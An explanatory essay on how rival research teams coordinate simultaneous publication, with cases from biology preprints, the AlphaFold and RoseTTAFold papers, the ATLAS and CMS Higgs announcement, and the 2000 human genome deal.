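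## How do rival laboratories arrange back-to-back papers?

Two rival laboratories that learn of each other's work before publishing can often agree in a single call to co-submit. Each writes its own paper, both submit at about the same time, and they ask the editors to publish the two together. Such agreements tend to be informal, and either side could break them.

### How the teams find each other

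In 2012, Chris Burge of MIT and Ben Blencowe of the University of Toronto sat next to each other in an airport on their way to a conference. Both study alternative splicing, in which a cell makes several proteins from one gene by cutting and joining copies of it in different ways. Burge mentioned that his group was comparing splicing across species, and they realised they were both close to publishing on the same question. They had known each other for years and had once overlapped in the same laboratory. According to Grens's *Simultaneous Release*, they agreed to try to publish both papers at the same time. The journal Science printed them back to back that December.

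Rivals now depend less on such luck, because many biologists post preprints, papers put online before peer review. The main preprint server for biology, bioRxiv, opened in 2013. *Shunning the scoop* (Lynggaard, Littlefair and colleagues, 2022) describes how a preprint brought together two teams that had each filtered the air at a zoo and identified the animals from the DNA in it. Elizabeth Clare's team in Britain had posted its paper. Kristine Bohmann's team in Copenhagen was two days from submitting its own when colleagues told her about the British one. Clare and Bohmann had published together before, and the teams soon held a video call and agreed not to race.

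All these agreements came too late to change more than the last few months of work. A preprint reveals a rival only after at least one team has finished its research, and Burge and Blencowe were also near the end of theirs.

### What they exchange

Burge summed up the arrangement as "we would not share our results, but we would share our publication status." The laboratories could tell each other how close they were to submitting, but neither learned what the other had found.

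Keeping the results private prevents each team from biasing its analysis toward the other's findings. Suppose one team's data show a strong effect in the liver, and it reads a draft in which the rival team finds none. It will recheck its liver data, and may find a sample to exclude or a threshold to adjust. It is much less likely to recheck the results that already match. After a few rounds, the papers agree more closely than the experiments did, and readers take the agreement as confirmation. If neither team reads the other's draft, the disagreement is published and other scientists can investigate it.

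Teams that keep their drafts private lose the chance to catch each other's mistakes and explain why their results differ. A rival who has just done the same experiment is probably the person best qualified to spot an error in it. The teams could keep some of this benefit by waiting to exchange drafts until both have finalized their analyses. The airborne-DNA teams, who were stricter, had each other's preprints but never read each other's revisions or reviewers' comments, because they did not want the papers to become more alike. The published versions still differed slightly in how two of the variables were related.

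A match between two teams' results is stronger evidence if the teams agreed to publish together before comparing them. The airborne-DNA teams already knew they had found the same thing when they made their agreement. If their results had clashed, they might have been less keen to appear side by side, so a collection of co-submitted papers probably overstates how often laboratories confirm each other. Burge and Blencowe made their agreement knowing that they shared a question, but they had agreed not to compare answers, so their two papers are a fairer test.

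It is safer for rival laboratories to agree to publish back-to-back before they compare progress, because a laboratory that learns it is ahead may no longer want to publish at the same time as its rival.

### Who waits, and for how long

The team that is ahead usually waits for the other to catch up. *Fear of being scooped is fuelling the replication crisis in research* (Hardy, 2021) describes two groups that reached the same unexpected result about the structure of flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika. Hardy was working at Monash University in Australia when he read a preprint by Max Renner of Oxford. After a few emails and a video call, Renner and his colleague Jonathan Grimes agreed to hold back their paper until the Monash group had finished writing theirs.

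The airborne-DNA teams waited for each other at every stage and submitted both their original papers and their revisions on the same day. Clare acknowledges that this slowed publication, but neither she nor Hardy says by how much.

Waiting to publish together harms readers less if the results are already public. Anyone could read the zoo and flavivirus preprints while the teams waited, so readers were missing only the peer-reviewed versions. Without a preprint, nobody else can use or check the finding while the leading team waits. If the result is urgent, the leading team should post a preprint or publish without waiting.

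Waiting can also put pressure on the slower team, which may skip a control experiment to avoid delaying its partner. But the agreement probably gave Hardy's group more time, because without it the group would have been competing against a finished paper and had every reason to submit at once. An open-ended promise could also tie the leading team to a partner that never finishes. The teams could limit the delay by setting a date after which the leader may go ahead alone, though the slower team would then face a deadline again.

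### Getting two papers through a journal

Rival laboratories can publish in one journal, as ATLAS and CMS did with their Higgs papers, or in two, as the human genome teams did in 2001. If they use one journal, its editor can control both publication dates but has to agree to the plan.

Clare and Bohmann wrote a joint letter to the editors of two journals, asking how to submit their papers separately but keep them linked throughout the review. One journal never replied, and an editor at the other read the papers but declined to send them for review. Somebody outside both teams then explained the situation to Current Biology, whose editor told the teams how to proceed and asked them to discuss both papers in each cover letter. Each paper went through its own peer review, and the journal printed them on consecutive pages in 2022.

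Hardy and Renner had a harder time. The journals they tried treated their papers as unrelated and sent them to different editors and reviewers, who reached very different verdicts. After several rejections, Hardy's group split its paper in two and submitted one half to Science Advances alongside Renner's paper. The journal accepted Hardy's paper and rejected Renner's, and letters from both groups failed to change the decision. Renner's group, which had waited, was now in danger of coming second. The other half of Hardy's work eventually appeared with Renner's paper in Nature Communications. If Hardy's group had not split its paper, it would have had to choose between publishing alone and withdrawing an accepted paper.

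ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in the life sciences, warns that a journal's editors may want only one of the two papers, or may reject one at the very end. It also warns that if the teams choose different journals, one journal usually has to rush to avoid publishing second. ASAPbio recommends that rivals choose a day and both post preprints, which gives them the same date without needing anyone's permission.

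Coordinated preprints are the easiest arrangement, but they equalise only the date. Hill and Stein found that much of the penalty for scooped papers came from the journals that published them. If a leading journal accepts one of two simultaneous preprints and rejects the other, that part of the penalty could remain. Some journals, including eLife, will consider a paper despite a rival's recent publication, which helps the second team even if the rivals have not coordinated.

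### When the editors propose a merger

Two other teams learned of each other only from the journal. In *Two Research Teams Submitted the Same Paper to Nature*, Robertson (2023) describes how her group of psychologists and a group led by the computer scientist Stefan Feuerriegel both studied whether negative headlines attract more readers. Both used a public archive from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same story. The groups submitted their papers to Nature Human Behaviour within three days of each other.

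Two teams had each submitted a registered report, a format in which the journal reviews the plan before the authors run the main analysis. The editors suggested combining the papers, and both teams agreed. The merged team wrote a single plan and tested it on data it had not yet seen. It found that negative words made people more likely to click on a headline and positive words made them less likely. Sadness also increased clicks, but anger had no effect.

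Robertson compares the original overlap to a simultaneous replication, but it was one only in a limited sense, because the teams had used different methods on the same data. Their agreement shows that the result did not depend on one team's choice of method. The unseen data guarded against fitting an analysis to patterns already noticed. However, all the data came from Upworthy, so neither check can show that readers of another website would behave the same way.

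A second paper gives less protection against error when both teams rely on the same data. As a rough illustration, suppose each team has a 10% chance of reporting a false result. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If half of each team's risk comes from a flaw in the shared data, both will be wrong just over 5% of the time.

The headline researchers therefore lost fairly little by merging. The airborne-DNA teams had more to lose, because they had sampled different zoos with different equipment. When an editor asked whether they had considered writing a single paper, they refused, to keep the replication visible. The flavivirus groups had even studied different viruses.

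### Citing each other, and the third team

The airborne-DNA teams agreed to cite each other's papers where appropriate. They also wrote the press release as a conversation between the two groups, and each team suggested that reporters contact the other. Christina Lynggaard, first author on the Danish paper, had worried that one study would get more attention, but she thought they got the same amount.

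Clare thinks that both papers attracted much more attention than they would have alone, partly because people liked the story of rivals who refused to compete. Extra attention like this can persuade a leading team to accept a tie. But some of the attention these papers received came from the story's novelty, and that part would presumably shrink if such agreements became routine.

Readers can learn from a citation that a matching paper exists, but not how independent the two papers are. Each team could add a sentence to its paper saying when the teams made contact and what they exchanged. Readers could then distinguish two separate experiments from two papers that became more alike after the teams made contact.

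An agreement between two teams can leave a third worse off. A laboratory that is a few months behind faces two matching papers instead of one, and an editor may see little value in another. A reader who commented on Hardy's article pointed out that such a laboratory might exist. This harm is more likely when the two teams talk privately, because the third cannot know there is an agreement to join. A public preprint at least gives it a chance to get in touch. Journals that accept scooped papers can also protect it if they apply the policy to teams outside the agreement.

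### Atomic physics, where rivals offered to wait

Chad Orzel, a physicist who studied collisions between very cold atoms as a graduate student, was surprised that biologists treated co-submission as new. In *Today in “AMO Physics Is Way More Pleasant Than Biology”* (AMO stands for atomic, molecular and optical), he recalls that a Japanese group twice beat his own to a result. Both times, the Japanese group told his about its work in advance and offered to delay publication slightly so the papers could come out together. Orzel's group declined, and both of its papers appeared later in the same journal, Physical Review Letters, one of the most prestigious in physics.

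While researching a short book on quantum simulation, Orzel also noticed that advances in cold-atom techniques often arrived in groups of two or three papers from different laboratories, all in leading journals. He saw no serious career penalty for coming second. This is only one physicist's experience, but it fits the bargaining model, in which the team that is ahead is most willing to agree to a tie when being first matters least. The other team also gains little from a tie in that case, which may be why Orzel's group turned the offer down.

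### The protein-structure papers of 15 July 2021

Two papers can share a date without any agreement between their authors. In late 2020, the AI company DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, but at first it described the method only briefly. David Baker's group at the University of Washington set out to recreate the system and built RoseTTAFold, which performed nearly as well. Nature published the AlphaFold 2 paper on 15 July 2021, and Science published the RoseTTAFold paper the same day.

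The available evidence suggests that DeepMind and Baker's group were racing and had not agreed to publish together. Baek (2021) and her colleagues in Baker's group wrote that they had worked "in the absence of a published method". In *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, Portside's reprint of a Nature news report, Baker described gloom among academics who did not know how DeepMind had solved their problem. The report gives the shared publication date but mentions no agreement. In *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, the university's own announcement, UW Medicine's press office contrasted Baker's group with DeepMind by stressing that the group had already made its method freely available. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* describes RoseTTAFold as ready "in time to publish" concurrently with AlphaFold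 2, wording that fits a team catching up.

The journals may still have influenced the publication date. Nature accepted DeepMind's paper on 12 July and published it only three days later, so someone rushed it. It is unclear whether the editors of the two journals spoke to each other or one journal matched the other's date. DeepMind had submitted the paper on 11 May, before Baker's group released RoseTTAFold to the public in June, so that release cannot have prompted DeepMind to write the paper, though it may have affected when it was published.

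These discoveries were also not independent, because Baek's group worked out several of its key ideas from DeepMind's presentation. RoseTTAFold's success is good evidence that those ideas work, but it does not show that a second team would have found them without help.

### How common is co-submission?

Scientists have widely differing impressions of how common the practice is. Marder, then deputy editor of eLife, wrote in *Scientific Publishing* in 2017 that the journal was "seeing a trend towards the co-submission of papers", but she gave no figures. Orzel replied that it had been reasonably common in his part of physics for more than twenty years. ASAPbio calls the situation "not infrequent". Bohmann could not remember hearing of a case before her own.

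Researchers have counted matching papers, which are much easier to find than agreements. The economist Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cited together in the same brackets, a sign that they report the same discovery. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that Bikard found 10,927 pairs and that journals had frequently printed the two papers back to back. But editors can put two papers together even if the authors have never spoken. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) describes back-to-back publication as often seen in Nature, Science and PNAS, and attributes the choice to the editors. A count of back-to-back papers would include some pairs without an agreement, and would miss coordinated preprints and agreements that involve two journals.

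A newer method also cannot establish whether rival teams coordinated. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to identify likely simultaneous discoveries, and its authors then checked 80 heavily cited papers by hand. They classed 34 as independent discoveries whose authors explicitly mention their counterparts, and 30 as cases where the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. A mention shows only that one team knew of the other by the time it published.

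Co-submission can involve only a small share of papers, because rival teams rarely make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Clancy puts the chance of this at roughly 2 to 3% for a typical academic project, and Hill and Stein's figure for structural biology was 2.9% of proteins. Important problems attract more rivals, so they should produce more cases.

Opportunities for back-to-back papers may be growing. Mainkar, Vankamamidi and Chandrasekhar (2021) argue in *More Twins in the Scientific Literature of the 21st Century* that similar papers from different groups have appeared together more often since 2010 because researchers and funders focus on the same popular topics. They add that editors may struggle to spot overlaps among so many submissions. If so, rivals who want to publish together will more often have to find each other, as Clare and Bohmann did, before an editor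 can help.

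## How did ATLAS and CMS come to announce the Higgs boson on the same day?

ATLAS and CMS announced the Higgs boson at the same seminar on 4 July 2012, where each team presented a separate result from its own analysis of its own data. The Higgs boson was the last undetected particle in the Standard Model, the theory that describes elementary particles and most of the forces between them. Both teams searched for it at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together. A Higgs boson breaks up at once, so the physicists looked for a surplus of the particles it leaves behind, such as pairs of photons or groups of four leptons (here electrons and muons), all indicating the same mass for the original particle.

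The teams had merged their results once before, for a conference in Paris in November 2011. According to the ATLAS blog, they first adopted the same theoretical estimates of how often the LHC should produce a Higgs boson and how often it should decay in each way, then worked out which uncertainties affected both experiments. Each team put its data into a shared format and passed it to the other. Both then calculated a combined result and compared answers. The process took almost ten months. The combination showed no sign of the Higgs boson and excluded masses between 141 and 476 GeV with 95% confidence. (A GeV, or billion electron volts, is roughly the mass of a proton.) By then each team had collected more than double the data used in the combination.

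A merger at that pace would have been too slow for the 2012 search, when the last data arrived about two weeks before the seminar, though a second attempt would presumably have gone faster. Bloggers suggested that the teams combine their results to reach a discovery sooner, but Joe Incandela, the new spokesperson (leader) of CMS, firmly rejected the idea, according to Overbye's New York Times account of the search, *Chasing the Higgs*. The teams later pooled their data to measure the particle's mass, in *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015), but only after each had established on its own that the particle existed.

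### The five-sigma threshold

Ordinary collisions, which physicists call the background, can produce a surplus by chance that looks like a new particle. Physicists measure the size of a surplus in standard deviations, or sigma (σ). By convention, three sigma counts as evidence and five sigma as a discovery. The probability that corresponds to five sigma is

p = 1 − Φ(5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 3.5 million, where Φ(5) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below five standard deviations above its mean.

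The value p is the chance that, if there were no new particle, the background would produce a surplus at least this large. News reports often misdescribe it as the chance that the discovery is a fluke. It also does not account for an undetected mistake in the analysis, which is one reason to want a second experiment.

One reason for such a strict threshold is that physicists look in many places. A three-sigma fluctuation at one mass has a probability of about 1 in 740. If a search covered 30 separate masses, the chance of finding at least one such fluctuation would be about 4%. The CMS discovery paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), calls this the look-elsewhere effect. The headline figures from 2012 are "local", meaning they are not corrected for it.

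An agreed threshold for discovery also helps rivals announce on the same day. Physicists don't count a four-sigma result as a discovery, so a team has less to gain from rushing one out. If both teams pass five sigma, both can claim the discovery even if one result is somewhat stronger.

CERN's Director-General, Rolf Heuer, was willing to relax the rule slightly. He later told Overbye that if both teams had fallen just short, he could still have called it a discovery, because their combined result would have passed five sigma. As a rough guide, two independent results of equal weight, z1 and z2, combine to (z1 + z2)/√2. Two results of 4.9 sigma make 6.9, and two of 3.6 make 5.1. The combination is valid only if both surpluses appear at the same mass and the teams have not made the same mistake.

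### What made a shared date possible

Physicists designed the ATLAS and CMS detectors partly so that each could check the other's results, as Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle* explains. Paired experiments were already common practice. Europhysics News (2019) lists UA1 and UA2, which discovered the W and Z bosons at CERN in 1983, and CDF and D0, which discovered the top quark in 1995 at the Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago. Most fields don't plan for rivals to confirm each other's results, but the LHC's plan included this check, and funders paid for it in advance.

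Both teams also depended on the same accelerator, so neither could get far ahead by running its experiment for longer. The ATLAS discovery paper, *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson* (2012), used about 4.8 inverse femtobarns (a measure of the quantity of collisions) of data from 2011 and 5.8 from 2012. CMS used up to 5.1 and 5.3. The totals, 10.6 and 10.4, differ by 2%. Both teams stopped recording data on 18 June 2012 to prepare their results.

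Both teams had already planned to report at the International Conference on High Energy Physics, which opened in Melbourne in early July. Fabiola Gianotti, the ATLAS spokesperson at the time, and Incandela (2022) recall in *Higgs10* that CERN's governing council met in the week of 18 June and decided that any news about the Higgs boson should come from CERN itself. The laboratory chose 4 July because it was the latest date that would let both spokespersons reach Melbourne for the main sessions.

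CERN announced the seminar on 22 June, before either team had reached five sigma, which committed both to presenting whatever results they had by the seminar date. Sharing a date did not guarantee a tie. If one team had presented a five-sigma result and the other a three-sigma result, the audience would have seen immediately which was ahead.

Heuer was an unusually powerful intermediary because he knew both results in confidence and ran the laboratory where both teams worked. He also decided what to call the result. Overbye (2012), in *Physicists Find Elusive Particle Seen as Key to Universe*, reported that Heuer settled on the word "discovery" only on the afternoon before the seminar. Heuer was too modest when he later told Nikhef's *You felt the eyes of the world on you* that he was "the guy who hands over the microphone".

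### What each team knew of the other's result

Rumours passed easily between the teams, which shared a building and a coffee bar. In December 2010, Guido Tonelli, then spokesperson of CMS, heard that ATLAS was pursuing a heavy new particle. The team he set up to search CMS's data found nothing after several days of frantic checks. Overbye reports that an ATLAS member later told Tonelli that a small bump on a CMS plot had encouraged the ATLAS search. An ATLAS physicist disputed this, saying his team had begun the study of its own accord.

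The teams could also reassure each other too soon. Before a conference in the summer of 2011, Vivek Sharma of CMS and Bill Murray of ATLAS opened their laptops in the CERN cafeteria and compared results. Both saw a surplus of W bosons, one of the signs of a Higgs boson. The teams presented the surplus at the conference, but it was a fluctuation, and it had disappeared a month later when they had twice as much data. The episode shows how persuasive two matching surpluses can be even when both are well short of the threshold.

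By 2012 the rules were stricter. Gianotti and Incandela updated each other almost daily but did not share the other team's results with their own. They write that only they and Heuer knew both teams' results, although Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered?* adds a handful of CERN's senior managers. They kept the results apart to prevent leaks and stop the teams from influencing each other, much as Burge and Blencowe did with their splicing papers.

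Members of both teams confirm that the rule largely held. Andrew Hard, a graduate student on ATLAS, did not know whether CMS was seeing the same thing. Rao (2022), in *Discovering the Higgs boson*, recalls that he and his CMS colleagues did not know exactly what ATLAS had found. But thousands of people were involved, and according to Symmetry, the two groups mixed too much for strict secrecy in the last few days. By then the methods were fixed, so a rumour could have done less damage.

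Secrecy could not prevent bias from earlier results. Both teams had presented hints of a particle near 125 GeV at a public seminar in December 2011, so both knew where to look. A physicist who expects a bump there may unintentionally choose selection rules that make it larger. The usual protection is blinding, which means fixing the method before looking at the relevant data.

CMS blinded its analyses formally. According to CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012), the team developed them without looking at the range of masses where the Higgs boson could still be. Before the 2012 data arrived, it also agreed on how it would unblind:

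1. Reviewers would approve each analysis, and on 15 June the team would see the results from the first batch of data.
2. After that, the analysts would add new data as it passed quality checks, using the same methods.

At the first step, CMS found a signal of about four sigma in photon pairs and three sigma in groups of four leptons.

ATLAS used a looser procedure in its two main searches. It reported in its discovery paper that it tuned the photon and four-lepton analyses on simulated data and froze them before looking at the 2012 collisions. It reported hiding the range of interest only for a third search, which used W bosons. Freezing the method gives much of the same protection, because nobody can adjust the rules after seeing a bump in the new data. But ATLAS had also reanalysed its 2011 data with improved methods, already knowing where the surplus in that data lay.

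The two results were not fully independent. The teams had developed their statistical method together, and the earlier combination had relied on common theoretical estimates. A flaw in the shared method could have misled both teams. But they studied different collisions, using separate detectors and software, so the most likely mistakes would have affected only one of them.

### The seminar and the paired papers

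Incandela spoke first for CMS and Gianotti followed for ATLAS, reversing the order of the December seminar. Heuer remarked that they were not starting in alphabetical order, according to live notes on the blogging site Science 2.0. None of the participants explains in their accounts who chose the order, but alternating who goes first is a simple way to avoid ranking the teams. The order mattered to the speakers. After hearing the CMS result, Gianotti wondered whether anyone would still be interested in hers.

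The seminar figures below come from those notes and Science 2.0's companion notes on the ATLAS talk. The expected significance is the significance a team would typically find with the data it had if the Standard Model's Higgs boson existed.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Significance at the seminar | 5.0σ | 5.0σ from photons and four leptons; 4.9σ from all five types of decay |
| Expected significance at the seminar | 4.6σ | 5.9σ (all five types) |
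| Significance in the paper | 5.9σ | 5.0σ |
| Mass in the paper | 126.0 GeV | 125.3 GeV |
| Uncertainty in mass (statistical, systematic) | ±0.4, ±0.4 | ±0.4, ±0.5 |
| Submitted | 31 July 2012 | 31 July 2012 |
| Pages in Physics Letters B, volume 716 | 1–29 | 30–61 |

The two masses differ by 0.7 GeV. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty on that difference is about 0.9 GeV, so the results agree to within that uncertainty.

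The two teams looked equal at the seminar partly by luck. ATLAS did slightly better than it had expected and CMS did worse. If both had had average luck, CMS would have been well ahead. The choice of results also mattered. CMS included decays into tau particles (heavier relatives of the electron), which lowered its total to 4.9 sigma, while ATLAS was not yet ready to show its 2012 results for those decays. A strict reading of the five-sigma rule would have made ATLAS the sole discoverer because CMS had reported more of its data. But the audience had already applauded CMS's earlier figure of 5.0 sigma, and nobody seems to have insisted on applying the rule that strictly.

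ATLAS reported a higher significance than CMS in the papers. After the seminar it added its 2012 search for decays into W bosons, which raised its significance to 5.9 sigma, as ATLAS (2012) announced on the day of submission. But the teams submitted to the same journal on the same day, as they had in February 2012 with their December results. The ATLAS paper appeared first in the journal, while CMS had presented first at the seminar. When the theorists François Englert and Peter Higgs won the Nobel Prize in 2013 for predicting the mechanism behind the particle, the citation named both experiments.

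### How much of a race remained

Many of Incandela's colleagues had behaved as though they were in a race, although he told Overbye in early 2012 that there was "no race". The clearest case came in April 2011, when Sau Lan Wu's group within ATLAS wrote an internal note claiming a four-sigma surplus of photon pairs near 115 GeV. The abstract, which CBS News reprinted, put the rate at about thirty times what theory predicted. Someone posted it anonymously on a physics blog within hours, before ATLAS had checked the claim.

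Hundreds of physicists, including Sharma, left their holidays and families to return to CERN. Science 2.0 reported that the peak turned out to be a fluctuation when ATLAS released a larger dataset. Wu later explained her haste to Overbye: "I thought CMS would go on vacation and we could get ahead." Tonelli thought the scare had helped his own team because the fear of being scooped made people focus.

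In the race to find the Higgs, Wu's group could write a premature claim in a few days, but it could not publish one in ATLAS's name because the whole collaboration had to check and approve any result first. A small laboratory that sees a bump in its data does not face such a review. The leak made the claim public without ATLAS's approval, but the claim never became an official result.

The pressure remained intense to the end. Hard went to CERN every day for five months, including Christmas Day, and one meeting in the final week lasted more than ten hours. Once CERN had set the date, the two spokespersons had about a week to get a thousand pages of papers and reports through their collaborations' reviews. Incandela said that he felt "like a hunted animal". The shared date caused some of this strain. Although neither team could gain by finishing a day earlier, a team that wasn't ready would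 have to sit through the other's discovery with nothing to show, which neither wanted.

The Tevatron's two teams, CDF and D0, were not part of the arrangement. They had stopped collecting data when their collider shut down in September 2011. On 2 July 2012, two days before the CERN seminar, they presented a combined result that showed an excess of 2.9 sigma in decays into bottom quarks, for a mass between 115 and 135 GeV. Fermilab (2012) gave the probability of such a fluctuation as 1 in 550. In the laboratory's announcement, the CDF leader Rob Roser accepted that the LHC experiments would have to establish a discovery.

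In the bargaining model, a third team that publishes first can spoil a deal between two others. The five-sigma threshold prevented that here. The Tevatron teams pooled their data and announced first, but everyone, including their own leaders, agreed that 2.9 sigma was not a discovery. Their result was still valuable because the decay they studied was hard to observe at the LHC. With a vaguer standard of proof, their two-day lead could have led to a dispute over priority.

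I think CERN had already limited the competition between the teams before anyone set a shared date. The joint seminar changed little, because both teams were going to report at the same conference within days of each other and neither gave up much of a lead. CMS had the stronger signal in mid-June, while ATLAS was still waiting for its four-lepton events to appear. By Overbye's account, ATLAS reached 5.08 sigma on 25 June, and a second student confirmed the figure the next day. ATLAS announced the result nine days after reaching it, but it needed much of that time for internal approval anyway.

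The shared accelerator probably did more to protect the quality of the work. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist under pressure stops early and publishes worse work. ATLAS and CMS could not reach five sigma until the LHC had delivered enough collisions, so stopping early would have gained them nothing. Rivalry could still make them work harder on the data they had. CMS more than doubled the sensitivity of its tau search, CERN Courier reports, and performed each of its five main analyses independently at least twice. Nobody can say how much of that effort came from competition with ATLAS, but this kind of competition seems more likely to have improved the results than harmed them.

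## What did the genome deal of June 2000 settle?

The deal between the Human Genome Project and Celera settled when and how the two sides would announce their drafts of the human genome. It did not address who could use Celera's data, the question that had wrecked their earlier talks. The quarrel over credit resumed once the two sides could read each other's papers. They also had no agreed threshold for what counted as a draft genome, whereas the physicists who announced the Higgs boson twelve years later had one for claiming a discovery.

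### Two methods and two rules on data

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so both teams broke DNA into small random fragments, read them, and used computers to rejoin them where they overlapped. This method is called shotgun sequencing. It works badly where the genome repeats itself, because two fragments can match without coming from the same place.

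The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium, first cut the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters and mapped each one to its place on the chromosomes. It then sequenced the pieces one by one, which kept most of the confusion over repeated sequences within a small area. Celera skipped the mapping and applied the shotgun method to the whole genome at once. It read both ends of longer fragments and used the known distance between them to help the computer order the results. This saved the labour of mapping but made the computing much harder, and Celera still had to place many assembled stretches on the chromosomes.

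The two sides also had opposite rules on data. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the public project's partners agreed to post new sequence in free databases every 24 hours, according to the Nature editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020). Craig Venter, who later founded Celera, declined to take part. Celera sold access to its sequence by subscription, and the public scientists could use none of it. Because Celera could add all the public data to its own, its customers would always have at least as much sequence as everyone else, however fast the public project worked.

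### The launch and the first talks

Word got out on Friday 8 May 1998 that Venter had private backing for a plan to sequence the whole genome in three years. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, the New York Times reported that the company would race the public effort at vastly lower cost, using new machines that could run around the clock. The project's leaders met at Cold Spring Harbor in New York the following Tuesday. Sulston (2002) recalls in *The Common Thread* that they were "in various stages of shock, anger and despair". John Sulston directed the Sanger Centre, the project's main British laboratory, so his memoir is a participant's account, and it is hostile to Celera.

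The public project's centres responded by agreeing to produce a rough "working draft" of the whole genome first, aiming for the spring of 2000, and to leave the careful finishing until later. They had to stop choosing which pieces to sequence in an orderly way and complete the map on a much tighter timetable. This was probably the rivalry's largest effect on how anyone worked, and it came before the two sides had begun serious talks.

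Those talks took place in December 1999 and failed over data. Martinson (2000) reported in the Guardian that the public side offered to delay release by six to twelve months to protect Celera's business, but Celera wanted exclusive rights for five years. The offer would have relaxed the public project's own 24-hour rule. In March 2000 a letter from the project setting out the disagreement reached the press. Martinson reported that the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for the British sequencing, had apparently leaked it. Venter called the leak "a low-life thing to do", and Sulston described Celera's practice of selling public data along with its own as a "con-job".

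### Patrinos as broker

Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, later said that Clinton pressed for an end to the dispute. Yourgenome's educational history *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* adds that the approaching presidential election increased the desire for an amicable resolution. Time's *The Race Is Over* reports that Francis Collins, who led the public project, had been under pressure for months to settle with Venter.

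In late April Collins telephoned Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's share of the public project, and asked him to try to bring the two sides together. Patrinos invited Collins and Venter to his house on 7 May and served beer and pizza. The three men told reporters at a briefing that three more meetings followed there, the last a week before the announcement (White House, 2000). Nature's editorial also names Eric Lander, who headed one of the project's American sequencing centres, as a principal broker.

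Patrinos belonged to one of the two sides, as Lyell and Hooker had. But Venter took part in the talks and could refuse any term he disliked, whereas Wallace was on the other side of the world. Patrinos simply gave the rivals a private place to talk, rather than carrying confidential offers between them. The privacy offered some protection against another leak, and he later said that the ice melted surprisingly quickly once only the three of them were in the room.

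Negotiating in private created a problem for the public project, because Collins was bargaining on behalf of some twenty sequencing centres in six countries. Sulston was one of the four people responsible for the consortium's paper, yet he was only "vaguely aware" that Collins was still negotiating with Venter over publication later that year. Colleagues may not feel bound by terms their leader settles this way.

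### The four terms

Nature reported four terms at the time:

1. The two sides would announce their results together.
2. They would publish simultaneously, but in separate papers.
3. They would hold a joint meeting after publication to compare their results.
4. They would keep open lines of communication.

In *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, Clinton (2000) announced the second and third terms on 26 June, with Collins and Venter beside him and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, on a video link from London. Clinton promised simultaneous publication "later this year", but at the briefing afterwards Venter said that the parties had not decided where or when to publish.

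Only the first term had a definite date, and both sides met it at once. The others were promises to cooperate later, and the fourth was too vague to tell whether either side had broken it. The deal included no agreed account of who had done what, whereas the HIV settlement of 1987 had included a written history of the research and divided the royalties.

They had not agreed on data access either. When a reporter asked where the data would go, Collins said that the public project put its sequence on the internet every 24 hours. Venter said that Celera's data was available by subscription, and that academic scientists would get it from Celera's website when the company published. Nobody at the briefing tried to reconcile the two answers.

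The terms also did not cover how Celera would acknowledge the public sequence it used. Venter told the same briefing that Celera had "independently sequenced the genome". The public project's leaders attacked this claim in print less than two years later. The deal divided only the credit, and Celera kept its patents and its customers. It had filed for about two dozen gene patents by then, and Clinton praised biotechnology companies as "absolutely essential".

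### What the two sides had finished

Clinton called the achievement "the first survey of the entire human genome". The word "survey" was vague enough to cover both what Collins called a "working draft" and what Venter called a first assembly.

In London, Jane Rogers of the Sanger Centre told reporters that the public project had covered 97% of the genome, a figure that referred to the mapped pieces of DNA. According to Walgate, in *Public or private?*, the project had sequenced only 87%, and only 24% had reached its "gold standard" of 99.99% accuracy. It had brought 85% to draft standard, against a target of 90%. The project had already announced 85% at Cold Spring Harbor in May (Strivens, 2000, *Life Will Never Be the Same*), so its work reached no particular milestone on 26 June. The program that joined its sequence together had first run successfully only four days earlier.

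Celera was further from its original plan. Coverage is the average number of times that the reads include each letter of the genome. Celera had promised tenfold coverage and had 4.6-fold at the time of the announcement. The shortfall matters more than it might seem, because the number of separate pieces left after assembly falls very steeply as coverage rises. For random reads, a standard estimate is

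pieces = (c·G/L) · e^(−c(1 − T/L))

where c is the coverage, G is the length of the genome, L is the length of a read, and T is the shortest overlap that the computer can reliably detect. The table assumes a genome of 2.9 billion letters, reads of 550 letters and a minimum overlap of 40.

| Coverage | Letters that no read includes | Expected number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (June 2000) | 1.0% | 340,000 |
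| 5.1-fold (Celera's 2001 paper) | 0.6% | 240,000 |
| 10-fold (the original plan) | 0.005% | 5,000 |

The last row agrees with Venter's 1998 forecast of fewer than 5,000 pieces, reported by Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002) in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. With half the planned coverage, Celera should have expected about fifty times as many pieces. The formula leaves out repeats, which make assembly harder, and Celera's paired reads, which link pieces across the gaps between them. But it shows why Celera needed more data. Early in 2000, the company had said it would stop at about half its target and add the public project's sequence to its own.

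Sulston later wrote that the June event was dishonest to the extent that both sides had changed their definitions to call the draft complete. Agreeing on a date made such overstatement more likely. A team usually announces when its work reaches some standard, but once a president and a prime minister had set aside the same morning, it was easier to adjust the standard than to move the date.

Neither side could easily hold back its claim alone. If Celera had declared its genome assembled while the public project admitted it was five percentage points short of its target, newspapers would have named Celera the winner. Each side also had a reason to let the other's claim pass, because a challenge would have invited questions about its own. A rival usually has the strongest motive to expose a premature claim, and a tie removes that motive while it lasts.

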